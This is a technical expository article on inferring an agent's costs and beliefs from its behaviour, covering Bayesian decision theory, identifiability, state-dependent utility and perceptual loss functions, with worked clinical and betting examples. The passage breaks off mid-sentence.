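# Inferring an agent's cost function from behaviour when the agent is uncertain about a hidden state

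## The agent's problem and the observer's problem

Inferring a cost function from behaviour means working out from an agent's actions how bad it considers each possible outcome. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a machine. Its cost function specifies how bad each action is in each state of the world. A reward or utility function is the same function with the sign reversed, so the agent seeks high values instead of low ones.

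Inferring an agent's costs from its behaviour is harder when the agent doesn't know the state of the world, which is usually the case. A doctor cannot see whether a patient has an infection, and an investor cannot see next year's prices. Such an agent acts on a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible states, so its behaviour depends on both that belief and its costs. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics freely, an observer may not be able to tell from her prescriptions alone whether she thinks infections are common or thinks that missing one is terrible.

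Several fields have arrived at this question separately. Psychologists and neuroscientists need the answer to explain why people perceive and move as they do. As Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, someone who keeps throwing a bean bag short of its target may expect targets to be near, or may dislike overshooting.

Economists want to predict how people will behave under untried policies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. The rate had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Economists therefore used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the same people would behave under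 other taxes. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax would make most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have a different motive. They want machines to learn what people value when nobody can write it down. A chess program has an obvious reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but there is no such formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from demonstrations instead. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips. Route quality improved by 16 to 24 percent.

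### The forward problem

Computing the behaviour that follows from given beliefs and costs is the forward problem. Its standard form comes from Bayesian decision theory. There is a latent state $s$, a fact that matters to the outcome and that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent receives an observation $m$, such as a test result, which depends on $s$ but with some randomness. Before the observation the agent holds a prior $p(s)$, its probability for each state. The likelihood $p(m \mid s)$ gives how probable the observation is in each state. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the agent's belief after the observation:

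$$p(s \mid m) = \frac{p(m \mid s)\,p(s)}{\sum_{s'} p(m \mid s')\,p(s')}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent also has a cost function $\ell(a,s)$, the cost of taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. Since it does not know $s$, it cannot minimise the cost it will actually pay. It minimises the average cost over the states, weighted by the posterior:

$$a^*(m) = \arg\min_a \sum_s \ell(a,s)\,p(s \mid m)$$

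(The sum becomes an integral when the state is continuous, such as a distance.) The agent's policy is the rule that maps each observation $m$ to an action.

A doctor with a sore-throat patient faces a small version of this problem, one that *How do physicians decide to treat* uses to introduce medical decisions under uncertainty. The latent state is whether the patient has a streptococcal infection, and the doctor must decide whether to give an antibiotic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of such patients have the infection, and that a quick test comes out positive for 90 percent of patients with it and 20 percent of patients without it. Suppose also that the doctor's costs are these:

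| | Infection | No infection |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 2 | 2 |
| Do not treat | 10 | 0 |

The test is positive. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the infection and 90 of those test positive. Of the 900 without it, 180 test positive. So 90 of the 270 patients who test positive are infected, and the posterior probability of infection is one third. Treating costs 2 whether or not the patient is infected. Not treating has an expected cost of $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10 \approx 3.3$, so the doctor should treat, although the patient is probably not infected.

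After a negative test, the posterior is 10 in 730, or about 1.4 percent. Not treating then has an expected cost of about 0.14, far below 2, so the doctor should send the patient home.

There is a probability at which the two expected costs are equal. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the general formula, due to Pauker and Kassirer. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $H$ the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

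$$\frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

Here $B = 10 - 2 = 8$ and $H = 2 - 0 = 2$, so the threshold is 20 percent. The threshold varies by disease. Clinicians may treat malaria, which kills quickly, when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

### The inverse problem

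The observer's problem is the inverse of the agent's: to find the beliefs and costs that produced the observed behaviour. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment in which the experimenter knows the true state of the task and the participant sees only part of it. The participant has access to his or her own belief, which the experimenter cannot see. Both see the action. People sometimes press the wrong button, so the action may not match the decision behind it, and Ostwald and colleagues therefore model the two as separate variables.

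The observer must therefore form beliefs about an agent that is itself forming beliefs. *Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) calls this the inverse Bayesian decision theoretic problem. The task is to determine a subject's prior beliefs and loss function (the paper's term for the cost function) from the subject's responses to known sensory inputs. The paper uses two models. The subject's perceptual model, made up of the prior and the likelihood, describes how the subject assumes that hidden states produce sensory inputs. The experimenter's response model describes how sensory inputs lead to observed responses. It must contain the perceptual model, because the experimenter has to compute what the subject would believe after receiving a stimulus in order to predict the response.

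The experimenter specifies a perceptual model and a loss function with some unknown parameters, such as the strength of the prior or the penalty for an error. For any setting of those parameters, solving the forward problem gives a predicted response to each stimulus. The experimenter adds noise to the prediction, calculates how probable the actual responses are under each setting, and applies Bayes' rule a second time to get a posterior over the parameters. Daunizeau and colleagues call this "an inference about an inference".

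Their worked example shows how belief and cost become entangled, and how a second measurement can pull them apart. A subject has to estimate the average level of a noisy signal, and pays for every sample. Suppose the subject's prior is centred on zero with precision $\lambda$ (one divided by the variance, so a high $\lambda$ means a confident prior), the noise in each sample has variance 1, and each sample costs $c$. After $n$ samples the posterior variance is $1/(\lambda+n)$. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the expected cost is

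$$\frac{1}{\lambda+n} + cn$$

which is lowest at $n = 1/\sqrt{c} - \lambda$. A subject with $\lambda = 2$ and $c = 1/100$ takes eight samples. So does a subject with $\lambda = 4$ and $c = 1/144$, who finds sampling cheaper but feels surer at the start. The number of samples cannot tell these two apart.

The two subjects' estimates can reveal the difference between them. The best estimate is the sample average multiplied by $n/(\lambda+n)$, so if the eight samples average 6, the first subject answers 4.8 and the second answers 4. If the samples had averaged close to zero, both would have answered close to zero and the experimenter would have learned little. This is why Daunizeau and colleagues recommend strong signals. More generally, they recommend checking before collecting data whether two parameters affect the predictions in similar ways.

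In general, the inverse problem has more than one solution. Daunizeau and colleagues cite the complete class theorem, which states that any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule outperforms in every case) is optimal for at least one pairing of prior and loss function, and they add that this pairing is never unique. Finding a prior and a cost function that fit the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the agent reasons this way. Ostwald and colleagues similarly note that any policy can be made optimal if the cost function is sufficiently unconstrained, and that the result need not explain anything.

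To address this, Daunizeau and colleagues restrict the problem to a specific family of models and place the experimenter's own priors on its parameters. This often produces a single answer. But where two parameter settings predict the same responses, the choice between them depends only on the experimenter's prior. The problem is harder when the agent makes a sequence of decisions and its hidden belief changes at every step. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) address this case in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*.

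### What unlimited data would settle

Econometrics has precise terms for this difficulty. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) starts from what an observer could learn from unlimited data of the available type. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour in the situations observed. A quantity is identifiable if no two of its possible values are observationally equivalent, so unlimited data would determine it under the stated assumptions. It is partially identified if the data rule out some values but leave more than one, and the remaining values form the identified set.

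The sore-throat doctor illustrates all of these. An observer knows the doctor's prior and the accuracy of the test, and sees that she treats every patient who tests positive and nobody who tests negative. She treats at a probability of 1/3 and withholds treatment at 1/73, so her threshold lies somewhere between. By the threshold formula, the identified set for her ratio of benefit to harm, $B/H$, is the range between 2 and 72. Observing another ten thousand patients with the same test would not narrow this range, because they would produce the same two posteriors.

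Suppose the observer does not know the prior either. A second doctor believes that half of all sore-throat patients have the infection, and puts the cost of leaving one untreated at 4 instead of 10. After a positive test, her posterior is 82 percent and the expected cost of not treating is 3.3, so she treats. After a negative test, her posterior is 11 percent and the expected cost is 0.44, so she does not treat. The two doctors are observationally equivalent in this clinic because the second doctor's higher prior offsets the lower cost she assigns to leaving an infection untreated.

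The same problem arises in economics experiments. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, works out the best offer for six types of proposer, combining two utility functions (one selfish, one strongly fair-minded) with three beliefs about how responders will react. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are purely selfish but expect that a low offer would probably be refused.

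No number of patients will separate the sore-throat doctor from the second doctor, because the two have the same policy. Statistical imprecision, by contrast, shrinks as the sample grows. If the first doctor occasionally slips, ten patients may leave her policy unclear, but a thousand will make it clear. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits Koopmans with first formalising the distinction between identification and statistical imprecision in 1949, and says that only better data, not more data, can help with problems of identification. He had argued in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992) that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers already make but do not allow new kinds.

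A less accurate test could give the observer better data about the two doctors. Suppose both use a test that comes out positive for 60 percent of infected patients and 40 percent of uninfected patients. After a positive result, the first doctor's posterior is 14 percent, below her threshold of 20 percent, so she withholds treatment. The second doctor's is 60 percent, above her threshold of 50 percent, so she treats. This test distinguishes the two doctors, but other pairs of prior and cost would lead to the same decisions on every test.

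The observer can also separate the agent's beliefs from its preferences by knowing one of them in advance. If the observer knows the agent's utility function, the point at which the agent switches from one treatment to another reveals what it believes about their effects, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. Economists have usually assumed instead that people's beliefs are objectively correct, which leaves only preferences to infer. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski finds that assumption often "implausible in the extreme", because people trying to learn the true probabilities face the same problems of inference as the economists who study them. He recommends asking people for their probabilities directly.

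Sometimes the observer can also see how decisions turned out. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US veterans' health system, where patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random. They measured how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia, and how often a patient sent home without that diagnosis came back with it within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, so they must differ in accuracy. If they differed only in their costs, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases.

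These two rates alone support only a partial ranking by skill. Chan and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each radiologist chooses the best threshold given their own accuracy and costs. They estimated that radiologists, on average, treat a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as costly as an unnecessary diagnosis, with the ratio ranging from 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 7.91 at the 90th. These estimates depend on the radiologists having correct beliefs. A radiologist who overestimated how common pneumonia is would also diagnose it more often, and the fitted ratio would overstate their aversion to missing cases.

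## How beliefs and costs compensate for each other in a single choice

An agent's beliefs and costs can offset each other exactly, and the formula for expected cost shows why. After an observation $m$, the agent picks the action $a$ that minimises

$$\sum_s \ell(a,s)\,p(m \mid s)\,p(s)$$

(Bayes' rule also divides by the overall probability of $m$, but that number is the same for every action.) The cost, the likelihood and the prior enter only as a product. Take any positive function of the state, $\phi(s)$, multiply the prior by it and divide the cost by it:

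$$\frac{\ell(a,s)}{\phi(s)}\;p(m \mid s)\;\phi(s)\,p(s) \;=\; \ell(a,s)\,p(m \mid s)\,p(s)$$

The product is the same as before for every action and every observation, so the agent makes the same choices. The new prior may not add up to one, but dividing it by its total only multiplies every expected cost by the same factor.

In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) argue that beliefs and costs can compensate for each other in experiments where a participant estimates a quantity, such as duration or speed, from a noisy sensory measurement. They multiply the prior, the likelihood and the cost each by a separate function of the state. The best estimate for a given measurement stays the same as long as the product of the three functions is constant. Across a whole experiment, the likelihood can vary less because the probabilities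 of all possible measurements must add up to one in each state. A change in the cost can still offset a change in the prior.

Adding an amount to the cost that depends only on the state also leaves every choice unchanged, because it changes the expected cost of every action by the same amount. In the sore-throat example, treating cost 2 in either state and leaving an infection untreated cost 10. If we subtract 2 from both costs for infected patients, treating an infection costs 0 and missing one costs 8, and the doctor still treats the same patients. An observer can therefore learn how much worse a missed infection is than a treated one, but not how bad the doctor thinks it is that the patient is infected at all.

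### Two doctors with the same threshold

With two states and two actions, the doctor's whole policy comes down to one number. Let $\pi$ be her prior probability of illness, $C_M$ the extra cost of missing an illness compared with treating it, and $C_F$ the extra cost of a false alarm, meaning treatment of a healthy patient. She should treat when

$$\frac{p(m \mid \text{ill})}{p(m \mid \text{well})} \;>\; \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

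The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is in an ill patient than in a healthy one. The right side is her threshold.

Suppose Dr Adams thinks that 20 percent of her patients are ill and that a miss is four times as costly as a false alarm. Her threshold on the likelihood ratio of illness to health is $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$. Dr Brown thinks that half of his patients are ill and that the two errors are equally costly, so his threshold is $1 \times 1 = 1$. Both treat whenever the observation is more likely if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy.

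Giving them a better or worse test doesn't help to tell them apart:

| Test | Result | Likelihood ratio | Adams's posterior | Brown's posterior | Both doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive in 90% of ill, 20% of well | Positive | 4.5 | 53% | 82% | Treat |
| | Negative | 0.125 | 3% | 11% | Do not treat |
| Positive in 60% of ill, 40% of well | Positive | 1.5 | 27% | 60% | Treat |
| | Negative | 0.67 | 14% | 40% | Do not treat |
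| Positive in 51% of ill, 49% of well | Positive | 1.04 | 21% | 51% | Treat |
| | Negative | 0.96 | 19% | 49% | Do not treat |

Adams treats when the posterior is above 20 percent, and Brown when it is above 50 percent. Their posteriors differ in every row but always fall on the same side of their cut-offs, because the test's accuracy affects only the likelihood ratio and both doctors compare that ratio with 1. The same holds for any other test, provided both doctors know how accurate it is. The sore-throat doctors in the previous section had likelihood-ratio thresholds of 2.25 and 1, so a test with a ratio of 1.5 could lead them to different choices.

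The observer needs more than evidence about the patients to tell Adams from Brown. Acerbi and colleagues list three kinds of constraint that experimenters use. The form of the likelihood may come from theory, such as a known model of sensory noise. The experimenter may assume that participants adopt the costs built into the reward system. Or the experimenter may take extra measurements, in a separate experiment or under other conditions.

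Acerbi and colleagues also developed a way to check a design before running it, by simulating a typical participant and then looking for other model settings that would produce nearly the same responses. In a simulated task where participants reproduce the time between two flashes, the baseline design gave estimates of sensory noise and movement noise that traded off against each other and missed their true values. Estimates for a speed-perception task were fairly robust. Their model also assumes that the cost depends only on the gap between the estimate and the truth, which removes much of the freedom to rescale. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* likewise gives a less pessimistic account than earlier work of what behaviour can reveal.

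### Adding a known payment

A fine for missed illnesses can separate the two doctors. Suppose a false alarm costs each of them the equivalent of one unit of money, so a miss costs Adams 4 units and Brown 1. The hospital now charges a fine of $k$ units for each miss. The algebra is simplest with the inverse of the threshold, which is the prior odds of illness times the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

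$$\text{Adams: } \tfrac14\,(4 + k) = 1 + 0.25k \qquad\qquad \text{Brown: } 1\,(1 + k) = 1 + k$$

With a fine of 1, Adams's threshold falls from 1 to 0.8 and Brown's to 0.5. A negative result on the 60/40 test has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, so Brown now treats a patient with that result and Adams still does not.

An observer can use fines to measure a doctor's costs. If a fine on misses halves the doctor's threshold, the fine equals the doctor's own cost of a miss, which is 4 for Adams and 1 for Brown. If a fine on false alarms doubles the threshold, it equals the cost of a false alarm. Once the observer knows both costs, they can calculate the prior from the original threshold.

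All of this assumes that a unit of money is worth the same whether the patient is ill or well. It may not be. Someone deciding about her own treatment, for instance, may need money more if she turns out to be ill and cannot work. Let Clark be such a person. She puts the probability of illness at 20 percent, as Adams does, but money is worth four times as much to her if she is ill. A miss costs her one unit of money. Her inverse threshold is

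$$\tfrac14\,(4 \times 1 + 4 \times k) = 1 + k$$

which is the same as Brown's for every fine. The observer would conclude that Clark thinks illness has a probability of 50 percent and that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Both conclusions would be wrong. The fine has passed through the same function $\phi(s)$ as the rest of her costs, so it no longer provides a fixed unit.

### State-dependent utility

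Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. They encountered it while trying to infer beliefs from bets. The standard result in that field is a theorem Leonard Savage published in 1954 about acts, which are options whose consequences depend on the state, such as a bet or an insurance policy. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, the person behaves as if maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for each event and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

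That uniqueness depends on the convention that a given consequence has the same utility in every state. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) shows that without this convention, any belief $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state some probability can replace the agent's belief $\mu$. Multiplying the utility in each state by $\mu(s)/\tilde\mu(s)$ then leaves every act's expected utility unchanged. This is the same product argument as before, with utility in place of cost.

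His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may or may not recover. She can buy insurance that pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed, for a premium of \$10,000, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 percent, because a 90 percent chance of losing \$10,000 then balances a 10 percent chance of gaining \$90,000. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, she must put his chance of recovery at only 10 percent.

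*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) raises the problem using a similar case, and Baccelli (2015) develops it in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and someone wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he puts the chance at one half. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, he bets as though her chance were two thirds. If he would not care about money at all after her death, he bets as though she were certain to live. His bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms in both cases, so the observer cannot tell from them that the inferred probability is wrong.

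Some kinds of state-dependence can be detected from choices. Suppose losing his wife would make Mr Smith more cautious about money, so that his utility for $x$ dollars would be $\sqrt{x}$ instead of $x$. He can bet either on her operation failing, which has probability 0.5, or on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if it succeeds. For a prize of \$100 he prefers to bet on the less probable event, because $0.1 \times 100$ exceeds $0.5 \times \sqrt{100}$. For a prize of \$9 he prefers to bet on the operation failing, because $0.1 \times 9$ is less than $0.5 \times \sqrt{9}$. This reversal violates one of Savage's axioms, so the observer at least learns that the convention of treating utility as state-independent does not fit him.

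Without the convention, very little of Savage's uniqueness result remains. According to Baccelli, the observer can then infer from bets only that the agent assigns a nonzero probability to any event for which the stakes affect his preferences, and cannot tell which of two such events he thinks more likely.

Savage replied that the consequence needed a fuller description than "\$50". Mr Smith wins "\$50 and the operation has failed", which is a different consequence from "\$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that the theorem then requires preferences over impossible acts, such as one that delivers "\$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. The redescription also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, including the cases that insurance economists study. As Tsakas recounts, Savage conceded to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am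 willing to live with it".

That attitude is reasonable for someone who wants only to predict more choices of the same kind, because every admissible pairing of belief and utility predicts the same ones. It fails for someone who wants to know the belief or the utility itself. An investor, for example, may want to know what a property expert believes about future house prices to make her own decision, as Tsakas (2022) notes in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*. An observer who wants the cost function has a similar problem. Clark's fitted costs correctly predict her response to any fine, but they are wrong about how much worse she finds a miss than a false alarm.

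### Extra data that restore identification

The observer can address this by replacing the agent's prior with a known probability. Suppose the observer tells Adams, Brown and Clark that a patient comes from a group in which exactly 30 percent are ill, and asks them to decide without a test. Adams and Clark treat, because their cut-off is 20 percent, and Brown does not. By repeating this with other percentages, the observer can find each agent's ratio of costs, and then use the original threshold to work out the prior. This assumes that the agent believes the stated percentage, which the choices cannot confirm.

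Nobody can offer Mr Smith a series of operations on his wife with known success rates. A theorem by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, which Baccelli examines, uses hypothetical questions instead. Mr Smith ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "\$50 and the operation has succeeded", with the probability of each outcome given. Since his own beliefs play no part, the rankings reveal his utility in each state. His ordinary bets reveal the product of utility and belief, so dividing that product by the utility gives his belief.

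These rankings do not correspond to choices anyone could make. Preferring "\$100 and she lived" to "\$0 and she died" means comparing two worlds that Mr Smith cannot choose between. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs such preferences when the agent cannot influence the event. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler instead work within Savage's framework. They accept that the probabilities are not unique when utility depends on the event, and give an economic reason for selecting one set.

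Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, find the same problem in medicine. Their utility function is more general than usual because it can also depend on what would have happened under the other treatment. For example, a physician may mind a death she caused more than a death she failed to prevent. If she ranks treatment policies for only one population, many combinations of utility and belief explain her ranking. They recover a unique utility function by also asking her to compare a policy in one population with a policy in another.

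Jacques Drèze proposed using situations in which the agent can influence the outcome. Baccelli illustrates the idea with an archer who gets \$100 if he misses a target. The archer may miss on purpose, which makes it harder to infer how accurate he believes he is. But his efforts to bring about an event are also evidence of how much he wants it, which an ordinary bet doesn't provide. The approach cannot help with Mr Smith, who has no influence on the operation.

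Tsakas proposes that the observer look for a proxy, a second uncertain fact that the agent cares about only through the first. Suppose the paralysed husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife states the probability that he got the drug if he recovers, and the probability that he got it if he does not. Money may be worth more to her if he recovers, but if he does, it is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo. The unknown weight she puts on money therefore cancels out within each answer.

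Say she answers 80 percent and 40 percent. Her overall probability that he got the drug must be 50 percent, so her probability of recovery $x$ must satisfy

$$0.8x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.5$$

which gives $x = 0.25$. That figure includes the possible benefit of the drug. The probability that he recovers on the placebo is $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, out of a 0.5 probability of getting the placebo, so she gives him a 10 percent chance of recovering without the drug. Combined with her indifference about the insurance, this means that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

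The method assumes that the wife does not care which treatment her husband got once she knows his health, that the placebo leaves her original belief about his recovery unchanged, and that she believes the 50 percent figure. Choices can sometimes refute these assumptions but cannot verify them. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, which also replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The comparison seems fair, because it is easier to believe that the wife is indifferent between drug and placebo, given the outcome, than that she is indifferent to her husband's recovery.

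Data that identify utility in principle may still barely narrow its estimate in practice. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents who usually, but not always, pick the option with the highest expected utility. When all the choices involved unknown probabilities, the estimates of belief and utility traded off against each other, and realistic sample sizes barely narrowed them. Helzner then included choices with known probabilities, which determine utility with unlimited data. For the same total number of choices, including them narrowed the interval around the utility estimate by less than 1 percent. Helzner didn't choose the lotteries to be as informative as possible, so a better design might narrow the interval more.

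### Paying people to report their beliefs

Another way to learn someone's belief is to ask for it and pay for accuracy, using a formula called a scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, a person who reports probability $r$ for an event receives $1-(1-r)^2$ if it happens and $1-r^2$ if it does not. If she believes the probability is $p$ and wants the highest expected payment, her best report is $r = p$.

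The result changes if money is worth $w_1$ to her when the event happens and $w_0$ when it does not. Her best report becomes

$$r = \frac{p\,w_1}{p\,w_1 + (1-p)\,w_0}$$

For Clark, $p = 0.2$, $w_1 = 4$ and $w_0 = 1$, so she reports 50 percent, as Brown does. The observer got the same wrong answer from her response to the fines. A scoring rule is a set of bets, so her report, like her other bets, depends on $w_1$ and $w_0$ as well as on her belief.

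Such weights can arise without any unusual tastes. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that an expert's other stakes in an event can affect the probability they report, as can their utility for the payments. A farmer might put the chance of drought at 20 percent and know that a drought would cut her wealth to a quarter of its usual level. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to her in a drought. If the payments are small, she too reports 50 percent. To get an honest report this way, the observer needs an expert whose wealth does not otherwise depend on the event.

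Risk aversion also distorts reports. A very cautious person shifts their report towards 50 percent, because a report of 50 percent earns the same payment in either state. Experimenters can remove this distortion by paying in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in money, but the prize may still be worth more in one state than in the other. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) observe in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* that the theoretical literature stresses the strong assumptions or adjustments needed to infer beliefs from reports, and that empirical practice differs greatly from this literature. Asking without payment, as Manski recommends, avoids the effect of payments but gives people no financial reason to answer carefully.

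### What the complete class theorem allows

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, covers only admissible policies. For a given cost function, a policy is admissible if no other policy has an expected cost at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. Under the theorem, every admissible policy minimises expected cost for some prior, even with the cost function fixed. Chaganty (1986) notes that most textbooks prove the theorem for finitely many states, assuming that the set of attainable expected costs is bounded and closed from below.

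Dr Adams's costs and the more accurate test make a small example. Her four simplest policies have these expected costs:

| Policy | If the patient is ill | If the patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Treat after a positive test | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Treat nobody | 4 | 0 |
| Treat after a negative test | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Treating only after a negative test does worse in both states than treating only after a positive one, so it is inadmissible, and with these costs it is not optimal for any prior. The other three policies are admissible. The four policies can be plotted as points on a graph whose axes are the expected costs in the two states, and choosing between them at random can attain any point in the area they enclose. The admissible policies lie on the lower-left edge of this area. Each point on that edge has a straight line through it with no attainable point below the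 line, and the line's slope gives the prior odds at which that point is optimal.

Treating only after a positive test is a policy at a corner of the edge, where many such lines pass, so it is optimal for every prior between about 5 and 67 percent. A policy that randomises between treating everyone and treating only after a positive test is on a straight stretch of the edge, where there is only one such line, so the policy determines the prior exactly. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* describes a similar division between statistical estimators that determine their prior and those that are optimal for uncountably many priors.

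Treating only after a negative test isn't optimal unless the costs also change, for example if the doctor wants ill patients to go untreated and healthy ones to get the drug. If all outcomes cost the agent the same, every policy is optimal. Even an admissible policy is weak evidence of how the agent reasons, since a doctor may treat after every positive test only because her hospital tells her to.

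With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. Wald proved a version in which the set of states is compact (roughly, bounded and including its limits), according to *Bayes class and Wald class*. Without such conditions, an admissible policy may be optimal only for an "improper" prior, which is not a probability distribution because its total is infinite. Statisticians can enlarge the class of optimal policies to cover such cases, but T. Kusama found an example in which the enlarged class contained every possible policy.

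## Separating prior beliefs from error costs by varying the noise

Someone who estimates a length or aims at a target may care only about how far off they are. Their cost could then be $|a-s|^p$ for an estimate $a$ of a true value $s$. The exponent $p$ sets how much worse large errors are than small ones. Doubling an error doubles its cost if $p=1$ and quadruples it if $p=2$. If the observer can assume a cost of this form, they only need to infer $p$.

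*The loss function of sensorimotor learning* (Körding and Wolpert, 2004) is an early example of estimating an error cost from behaviour. People pointed at a target on a screen, and the computer shifted the point where they landed by a random amount. The shifts were skewed, usually small in one direction and occasionally large in the other.

When the shifts are skewed, the best aim depends on the exponent $p$. Suppose the computer moves the landing point 1 cm to the left three times in four and 3 cm to the right one time in four. The average shift is zero, so a person who minimises squared error aims straight at the target. A person who minimises absolute error aims 1 cm to the right and hits the target three times in four. With $p=4$, the best aim is 0.64 cm to the left, because the rare large miss now adds the most to the average cost.

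Körding and Wolpert varied the skew, measured how people's aim changed, and found an exponent of about 1.67. In this example, that exponent would put the aim 0.35 cm to the right. People therefore penalised large errors somewhat less than a squared-error cost would. A cost shaped like an upside-down bell curve, which levels off for large errors, also described people's aim well.

Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015) repeated the method with much noisier control in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*. Their 24 participants tracked a moving line with a cursor they steered by tensing forearm muscles. Without any added shifts, they missed by about 1 cm, compared with 0.025 cm in the pointing task. The median exponent was 1.69, almost the same as before. The bell-shaped cost had to be about eight times wider to fit, so the version fitted to pointing would not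 have predicted tracking. The type of feedback also matters. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* distinguishes costs based on the size of an error from costs based only on the chance of success.

These experiments could isolate the cost because the experimenters chose the distribution of the shifts and participants could learn it from feedback. In experiments on perception, the experimenter often knows neither the prior nor the exponent. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out when responses alone are enough to infer both.

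### Precision and bias

In their model, a stimulus $s$, such as the orientation of a line, produces an internal measurement

$$m = F(s) + \delta$$

where $F$ is a smooth function that always rises and $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Where $F$ is steep, similar stimuli produce clearly different measurements. The Fisher information captures this:

$$J(s) = \frac{F'(s)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

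$J$ measures the precision of the senses at $s$. When noise is small, an estimate based on the measurement alone has a variance of about $1/J$. The smallest difference a person can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{J}$, so $J$ is four times higher where that difference is half as large.

An observer can recover $J$ without knowing the prior or the cost. Both affect the estimate a person gives for each measurement, but a higher measurement still leads to a higher estimate, so the order of two estimates shows the order of the two measurements. Suppose a person judges two lines whose orientations differ by 1 degree. The two estimates will be in the right order 57 percent of the time if $J$ is 1/16 (with orientation in degrees) and 64 percent of the time if $J$ is 1/4.

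The average error, or bias, then carries information about the prior. Writing $\pi(s)$ for the prior, Hahn and colleagues show that a person who minimises squared error has, when noise is small, a bias of

$$\text{Bias}(s) = \frac{1}{J(s)}\big(\log \pi(s)\big)' + \left(\frac{1}{J(s)}\right)'$$

where the prime means the slope with respect to $s$. The first term pulls estimates towards stimuli that the person considers more probable, and pulls harder where precision is low. The second pushes estimates away from stimuli that the person perceives precisely. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) uses a similar decomposition to explain why people misjudge probabilities.

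If the observer knows $J$ and the bias, the formula gives the slope of the log prior everywhere, and so the prior itself. This also works for any other known exponent. In one simulation with a known squared-error cost, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shape of the prior. Small noise is important here because large noise can obscure the prior's details.

### Exchanging a prior for an exponent

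The exponent affects the bias because differences in precision skew the posterior, giving it a longer tail on the side where precision is lower. A higher exponent moves the best estimate towards that tail, just as it moved the best aim in the pointing example to prevent rare large misses. For a general exponent $p$, the second term of the bias formula is multiplied by $(p+2)/4$, which equals 1 when $p=2$.

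A different prior can cancel this change. When noise is small, a person with prior $\pi_1$ and exponent $p_1$ gives the same pattern of responses as one with exponent $p_2$ and the prior

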